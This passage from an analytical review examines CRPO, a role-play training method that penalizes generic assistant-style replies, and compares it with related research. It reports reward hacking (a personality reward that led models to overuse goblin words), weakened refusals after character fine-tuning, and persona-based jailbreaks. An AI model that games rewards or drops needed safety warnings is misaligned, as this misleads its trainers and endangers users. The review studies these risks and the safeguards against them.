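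The results fit the purpose of the generic reply better than the written account of them does. Behavior includes speaking style, which a reply written without the profile should lack. The larger drop came in a test where Zhou and colleagues replace the behavior in the profile with a random new description, so the model can't rely on what it already knows about the character. On this test, the untrained model scored 3.692, CRPO 3.717, and CRPO without the generic reply 3.417. One would expect these scores if the rest of the training eroded style and the generic reply prevented it. But the other reinforcement-learning methods, which use no generic reply, range from 3.208 to 3.717 on the same test, so a difference of 0.300 between single runs isn't conclusive.

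The results for engagement and human-likeness are less favorable. In the table, GRPO and PPO score higher than CRPO on both, and the untrained model scores higher than all three on human-likeness. *CRPO* nevertheless claims in an appendix that its method has a substantial lead over methods such as GRPO and PPO on both measures. Training with CRPO lowered engagement from 3.270 to 3.130 on Qwen3-8B and from 3.320 to 2.785 on the Llama model. Engagement on Qwen3-8B fell even more without the generic reply, so something else in the training is probably the cause. A reward for matching a reference reply does little to encourage asking questions or keeping the user interested.

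Zhou and colleagues report that the judge's English scores correlate with human scores at only 0.53 for both engagement and human-likeness. Small differences in the judge's scores on these dimensions are therefore poor evidence in either direction.

### Morality

CharacterBench has two tests of morality. Stability measures whether a character stays moral when the user's messages are toxic, and robustness whether it does so when its own profile is toxic. The generic reply moved them in opposite directions:

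| Training | Stability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.800 | 4.684 |
| GRPO | 4.863 | 4.861 |
| CRPO | 4.925 | 4.659 |
| CRPO without the generic reply | 4.888 | 4.823 |

Judges score the stability and robustness tests on a two-point scale. The decimals in the reported scores fit a conversion that gives 2.5 for a failure and 5 for a pass, with about 200 replies per test. If that is right, 6 of CRPO's replies failed on stability, compared with 9 from the version without the generic reply, which is no real difference. On robustness, 27 of CRPO's replies failed, compared with 14 from the other version.

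The other versions of CRPO that kept the generic reply scored 4.697 and 4.635 on robustness, or 24 and 29 failures. All three runs with the generic reply thus did worse than the one run without it. A plausible reason is that following a toxic profile closely conflicts with staying moral, and the generic reply is what a well-behaved assistant would say.

The evidence is still limited. The untrained model failed 25 of these tests, so CRPO lost GRPO's improvement but didn't fall far below the starting point. GSPO, a GRPO variant that adds no generic reply, scored the same 4.659 as CRPO. On the Llama model, CRPO scored 4.873 and GRPO 4.861, so the drop didn't recur.

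### Other tests

One generic reply per group gave the best results on CharacterBench, and adding more made them slightly worse. Tang and colleagues recommend one because extra replies use more computation without improving results. If the group size stayed at seven, each extra generic reply also replaced an attempt at playing the character, so the model had fewer examples of its own behavior to learn from.

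The overall gain on the Llama model was small, from 3.781 with GRPO to 3.832 with CRPO. Tang and colleagues also tested both models on SocialBench, which measures how well a model understands role-play dialogue and was not used in training. CRPO averaged 0.802 with Qwen3-8B and 0.699 with Llama, compared with 0.776 and 0.636 for GRPO. On the part that tests role style, CRPO scored higher than GRPO with Qwen3-8B (0.922 against 0.892) but lower with Llama (0.704 against 0.718). The average gains make it less likely that CRPO only taught the models to score well on CharacterBench, but the paper includes no SocialBench results for CRPO without the generic reply.

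In a human evaluation, four graduate students in human-computer interaction held four-turn conversations with 20 characters from CharacterBench, played by six models, and then compared the models in pairs without knowing which was which. A model won only if it was better on both knowledge and style. CRPO did best, and agreement between the raters was substantial on the subset checked (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement).

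This shows that people, as well as the judge model, preferred CRPO's replies. The evaluation compared complete methods, so it doesn't show how much the generic reply contributed. Four turns are also too few to show whether a character stays consistent in a long conversation.

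## Risks of rewarding difference from a generic style

Tang and colleagues designed CRPO to make a model's replies as different as possible from its generic ones, but a user talking to a character, such as a ship's cook, wants replies that match the character's description. While the model still sounds like a polite assistant, making it less generic serves both goals. Once the obvious generic phrases are gone, further training can make the replies more different without making them match the description better.

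### Three aims

A reply can fit the described character, differ from the generic reply, and be distinctive, meaning that a reader could tell it apart from what other characters would say. These are three separate aims, but they are easy to confuse because a good reply in the voice of a ship's cook, for example, achieves all of them.

A reply can fit a character and still match the generic assistant's reply. A hotel receptionist whose profile describes her as courteous, patient and brief may answer a question about check-out times in exactly the assistant's words. Training against the generic reply would then penalize the right answer. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared language models' internal activity as they played 275 roles. The activity for a consultant, reviewer or tutor was much like that of the default assistant, while the activity for a bard or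 a ghost was very different.

Rewarding distinctiveness can conflict with fitting the character. Two receptionists with the same profile should sound alike, and the model could make them easy to tell apart only by inventing traits that aren't in the profile.

A character can sound unlike a generic assistant without being distinctive. If a cook, a pirate and a witch all growl and call the user "ye", none of them sounds like an assistant, but nobody could tell them apart. Among such characters, a butler who talks like a chat assistant would be the most distinctive.

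Some training methods reward distinctiveness separately. In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) turn each role-play reply into a vector that represents its meaning and give a higher reward to replies far from the center of their group. A judge's preferences provide a second reward. If six replies in a group sound like similar cooks and one sounds like a polite assistant, the diversity reward would probably be highest for the assistant-like reply, which CRPO's style reward is meant to score lowest.

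### The argument for generic negatives

The argument for using generic replies as negatives has three premises:

1. The generic reply differs from the wanted reply only in style.
2. The reward detects that difference.
3. Moving away from the generic reply moves the model towards the wanted one.

If all three were true, a generic reply would be an ideal negative sample, because the model can write one for any prompt with almost no compute.

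### Differences in content

Suppose a user asks the cook how to prepare mussels picked off a harbor wall. Any good answer warns that harbor shellfish can be poisonous. Suppose also that 90% of generic replies include this warning, but only 50% of the replies the policy writes as the cook do, and that no reward depends on whether a reply includes it.

Let $c$ be 1 if a reply includes the warning and 0 if it doesn't, and let a single parameter $\phi$ control the policy's probability $p$ of including it. Then

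$$\frac{\partial\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial\phi}=c-p$$

For fresh samples from the policy, $c-p$ averages zero. For generic replies it averages $0.9-0.5=0.4$. The generic reply has a negative advantage, so training pushes $\phi$ in proportion to

$$0.5-0.9=-0.4$$

and the cook gives fewer warnings. The push also grows as the warnings become rarer, to −0.6 when 30% of the cook's replies include one and −0.8 when 10% do. This is the unlimited cross-entropy term at work on a sentence that the user needs.

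The same parameters produce both kinds of reply, so the assistant might start to omit the warning too. That would weaken the push to omit it, but only because the assistant had also become less safe.

This effect is only calculated, and CRPO's mixed morality scores neither confirm it nor rule it out. There is better evidence that training a style can change content. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) fine-tuned five models on chatbot replies from 1,617 real conversations, rewritten to sound warmer while keeping their content. On questions about general facts, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, the models' error rate rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. When users expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models was 11.9 points.

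So training on examples that differ from ordinary replies only in style may still change a model's accuracy. But in the same study, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on cold, terse rewrites of the same conversations, and the change in error rates ranged from a 13-point fall to a 3-point rise. Cold replies also depart from the default style, so the loss of accuracy seems to come from warmth in particular.

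Training a model to play characters can also weaken its refusals. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 95 copies of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, each on one character's dialogue. On average, fine-tuning reduced the share of harmful requests the models refused from 98.5% to 74.8%, with larger drops for more villainous characters. The training used only examples to imitate, so refusals can weaken without negative samples in a generic style. The experiment doesn't show whether adding such samples would weaken refusals further.

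Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Darkness*, varied the share of villain dialogue in the training data from 0% to 50%. As the share rose, the model scored better on role style and role knowledge and worse on questions about offensive and biased content. They also compared fine-tuning alone with fine-tuning followed by preference training, using DPO or one of two related methods, ORPO and SimPO:

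| Training | Llama: style | Llama: safety | Mistral: style | Mistral: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.576 | 0.550 | 0.651 | 0.645 |
| With DPO | 0.623 | 0.475 | 0.716 | 0.597 |
| With ORPO | 0.639 | 0.482 | 0.674 | 0.654 |
| With SimPO | 0.601 | 0.390 | 0.596 | 0.598 |

On the Llama model, all three methods raised the style score and lowered the safety score. The results on Mistral were less consistent. ORPO slightly improved both scores, and SimPO lowered both. The safety questions are multiple-choice, so they test whether a model recognizes harmful content more than whether it produces any.

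Some of this cost comes from fitting the character and would arise even if training never compared a villain with an assistant.

### What the reward detects

The reward can separate the cook's replies from generic assistant replies without measuring how good the characterization is. Any feature that is common in high-scoring replies and rare in generic ones is enough to separate them, and the model may learn that feature instead of the character.

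OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such case. OpenAI trained its models with a reward for playing a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT offered, and the models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward favored answers with creature words over answers to the same problems without them. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so it mentioned them nearly 80 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

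Although the reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, creature words also increased by nearly the same proportion in training samples without it. OpenAI later found many creature words in the fine-tuning data for a later model, GPT-5.5. That model used them more often than its predecessor, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality.

This case shows that personality training can lead to reward hacking through a surface marker, though it involved no generic negatives. Adding them would probably make the problem worse. If the cook says "Arr" and the assistant never does, a judge that rewards "Arr" will score the generic reply even lower, and making that reply less likely can't discourage the use of "Arr".

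A judge can also make the opposite mistake and reward features of the generic style. In *MOA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) train role-playing models with separate scores for basic dialogue, knowledge of the character, and style. They note that long replies full of facts can score higher on knowledge even when the facts are redundant, and that long, bullet-pointed replies often don't suit the character. A model trained with such a judge could raise its knowledge score by sounding more like an assistant.

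### Where a push away from the assistant leads

Training against the generic assistant manner can favor overacting because of the squeezing effect. Suppose a policy playing a cook uses a generic manner 50% of the time, an overly theatrical one 30%, and one that fits the character 20%. One step of size 1 against the generic manner raises the theatrical one by 12.5 percentage points and the fitting one by 5.6. The ordinary replies in the group can correct this only if the judge prefers the fitting manner to the theatrical one.

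Lu and colleagues show what can happen when a model moves far from its default persona. They averaged each model's internal activations while it played each role and looked for the main ways the roles differed. In all three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B), the roles differed most in how much they resembled the default assistant. The researchers call the direction from the average role to the default persona the Assistant Axis.

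They then pushed the models away from the assistant by adding a vector to their activations at every token. The test roles were close to the assistant, such as a debugger or an economist. Without the push, the models usually took on the job but still identified as an AI. With a moderate push, they were more likely to adopt the role fully. For example, Qwen introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With an extreme push, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, poetic prose, whatever the role. Qwen often invented a human life story.

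So the third premise can hold for a moderate push and fail for a large one. This pattern is worrying because a generic negative keeps pushing after the model has reached the right distance. But steering with one fixed vector is much cruder than training, where ordinary replies and their rewards also guide the model. An overshoot of this kind in CRPO is therefore only an inference.

By the same inference, training could make many characters converge on one manner. CRPO pushes against the assistant's style whether the character is a cook or a street vendor. The Assistant Axis shows that models represent "not the assistant" as a direction common to many roles, so training could easily move every character along it. The extreme steering results are the closest evidence that such a shared manner exists.

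Distance from the assistant is also moderately correlated with harmful answers. Lu and colleagues asked Qwen to play a role and answer a harmless question, then asked for something harmful. The further the first answer was from the assistant, the more often the model complied (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52, or roughly 15% to 27% of the variation). The choice of role also matters, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave harmful answers more often.

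Rewarding difference can also lead to caricature. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) defines a caricature as a reply that a reader can tell apart from the default and that exaggerates the persona's defining traits at the expense of the topic. Difference alone isn't enough, because a persona may have good reason to answer differently.

They had GPT-4 write forum comments and interview answers as members of various demographic groups. To test for difference, they trained a classifier to separate these from answers with no specified persona. They measured exaggeration on a scale from 0 (a typical answer about the topic with no persona) to 1 (a typical answer by the persona with no topic). In one example, a simulated nonbinary person asked to comment on computers and electronics wrote about identity, while an unspecified "person" wrote about the topic.

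In the interviews, the classifier was over 95% accurate on average for every persona, so its accuracy did not help identify caricatures. Any reward based on difference from the default has this problem, because it can be at its maximum both for a believable cook and for a caricature who talks about rum and rigging but never about cooking.

CRPO's generic reply answers the user without a persona, and a reply of that kind defines zero on the exaggeration scale. Training the model away from it may therefore also move the model away from the topic. GPT-4 produced its caricatures from prompts alone, so they are evidence that models exaggerate personas, but not that generic negatives make the exaggeration worse. Exaggeration was strongest on broad, uncontroversial topics and weaker on specific ones, which suggests that detailed questions would make better training prompts than "tell me about the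 sea".

### Training against default answers

Lambert writes in *Crafting Model Character and Products* that the core trade-offs of character training were still unknown in 2026. The tested method most similar to CRPO's contrast is a public one from *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), which uses DPO to make in-character answers more likely relative to the model's own default ones.

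Each persona starts from about ten handwritten statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A stronger model uses them to write the preferred answers to a set of questions. The model in training answers the same questions without any instructions, and these default answers become the rejected ones. The training loss combines the DPO loss with a KL penalty and a small term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answers. In a second stage, the model writes 12,000 reflections and conversations in its new persona and is trained on them with ordinary fine-tuning.

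Maiya and colleagues trained three small models on 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately harmful ones. To test robustness, they gave each trained model a conversation that began with a generic answer from the original model and asked it to continue. A classifier predicted which of the 11 personas had written the continuation. They also used a language model to judge which of two answers was more coherent. The F1 score in the first two rows measures how well the classifier identified the persona, with 1 as the maximum.

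| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona recognized, DPO stage only (F1) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Persona recognized, full training (F1) | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Full training more coherent than a persona prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Full training more coherent than steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| Full training more coherent than the DPO stage only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

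These results count against two of the worries. The classifier could tell the personas apart, so training against default answers didn't make them all sound the same. The fully trained models were also coherent, although the last row suggests that much of this coherence came from the second stage, which uses no negatives. The same model wrote the preferred answers and judged coherence, so it may have favored its own style.

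The effects on accuracy are mixed. Maiya and colleagues report no notable loss of ability except with the harmful persona. But on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, Qwen fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving persona and to 47.9% with one devoted to human flourishing. The standard errors are about 1.2 points, so these drops are unlikely to be due to chance. With the same two personas, Llama lost 0.5 and 3.0 points, and Gemma gained 2.7 and 0.6. Qwen gained over ten points on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning.

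The instructions for the stronger model forbid "any meta-level commentary or disclaimers", which may make the trained model less cautious. If the default answers contain useful disclaimers, DPO trains the model to prefer answers without them. None of the five ability benchmarks measures whether the model still gives such warnings.

The method also differs from CRPO in ways that should make it safer. Every rejected answer is paired with a good one, which gives the model a specific target, and DPO's push weakens as the model learns to favour the good answer over the rejected one. The results therefore support training against default answers when there is a good answer to train towards, but they are weaker evidence for a persistent push against a generic reply.

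The definition of success also depends on how the model will be used. Maiya and colleagues want a persona that persists when a user asks the model to stop role-playing, because each of their models has only one persona. A model that plays thousands of characters should be able to stop playing any of them, such as the cook, when asked.

### Safeguards

To get a negative sample with matched content, the model could rewrite one of its own in-character replies in the assistant's voice, keeping every fact and warning. If both versions mention the poisonous mussels equally often, the contrast on the warning is $0.5-0.5=0$. Neither CRPO nor *Open Character Training* does this. Ibrahim and colleagues' rewrites show that such text is easy to produce, but their results show that matched content doesn't guarantee unchanged accuracy. When good and bad replies share most of their wording, lowering the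 probability of the bad one can also limit how much the probability of the good one rises, as Deng and colleagues found in mathematics.

*A separate reward for quality and safety.* A bonus for including the warning can cancel the push against it, but the bonus has to be larger if it is added after the warning has become rare. For example, a group might have six ordinary replies with an average reward of 0.75 and a generic one with 0.1. Without division by the standard deviation, and if generic replies can earn the bonus too, the bonus has to be about 0.15 to balance the push when half of the cook's replies include the warning. When only a tenth do, it has to be about 0.41, because training then has few examples to reinforce.

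Adding rewards together can also hide a failure on one measure. In an example from Liao and colleagues, three replies each get full marks on two out of three measures and zero on the third, so their totals are equal. If one of the measures were safety, a reply could make up for a missing warning by scoring well on style. *MOA*, whose three measures don't include safety, deals with such conflicts by focusing on one measure at a time and ignoring replies that do badly on it but well on the others.

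*The Rise of Darkness* tested an explicit safety preference, but its fine-tuning used no generic negatives. Its method scores every training reply for safety and role-play quality, and the model learns to output target scores before each reply. With extra training on risky conversations, the Llama model's safety score rose from 0.550 to 0.649 and its average role-play score rose from 0.593 to 0.633. The Mistral model's safety score rose from 0.645 to 0.722, but its average role-play score fell from 0.673 to 0.644.

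The penalty could be capped, so that training stops pushing down the generic reply once it is improbable enough. TOPR's shrinking weight does this and worked on mathematics, but it wasn't tested on style. Lu and colleagues capped the distance from the assistant directly, by correcting the model's activations whenever they moved too far along the axis. This cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall benchmark performance. But they set the limit near the assistant's typical position, which would probably restrain the cook too. Role-play would need a looser limit, perhaps a different one for each character.

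Contrastive decoding uses another kind of limit. It generates text by choosing words that are much more likely under a strong model than under a weak one. On its own, that rule can select absurd words that are very unlikely under both models, so the method only considers words with at least a set fraction, typically a tenth, of the probability of the strong model's top choice. Suppose the model with the cook's description gives "Aye" a probability of 0.30, its highest, and "Zounds" 0.0002, while the model without it gives them 0.02 and 0.000001. "Zounds" has the larger ratio, 200 against 15, but falls far below the cut-off of 0.03. CRPO has no such cut-off, but a similar rule in training could give credit for being unlike the assistant only to replies that are already plausible for the character.

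An ordinary KL penalty does little to prevent the loss of generic replies, but a targeted one works better. Zhao and colleagues identified the training examples most likely to weaken safety for each character and penalized the model for moving away from its original behavior on those examples. The table shows average refusal rates on three sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the targeted penalty |
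|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |

The penalty recovered between 56% and 82% of the lost refusals, and role-play scores stayed within 0.3 points of those from ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty is the best-tested safeguard for role-play, although the experiments didn't include generic negatives.

Tests outside the trained style uncovered both the spread of goblins and the errors of warm models. Standard tests can miss such problems, because Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models did about as well as the originals on those for knowledge, mathematics and refusals, though one model's knowledge score dropped. For a model trained with a method like CRPO, useful tests would check whether the model still gives necessary warnings, both with and without a character's description, and whether readers can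 tell characters apart once their names and catchphrases are removed.

Removing stock phrases from the training data is a narrower change that might avoid some of these risks. Lambert describes much of character training as controlling the specific language in that data, for instance by removing "Certainly". This makes the model sound less generic without penalizing the rest of the reply, including any warning about the mussels.
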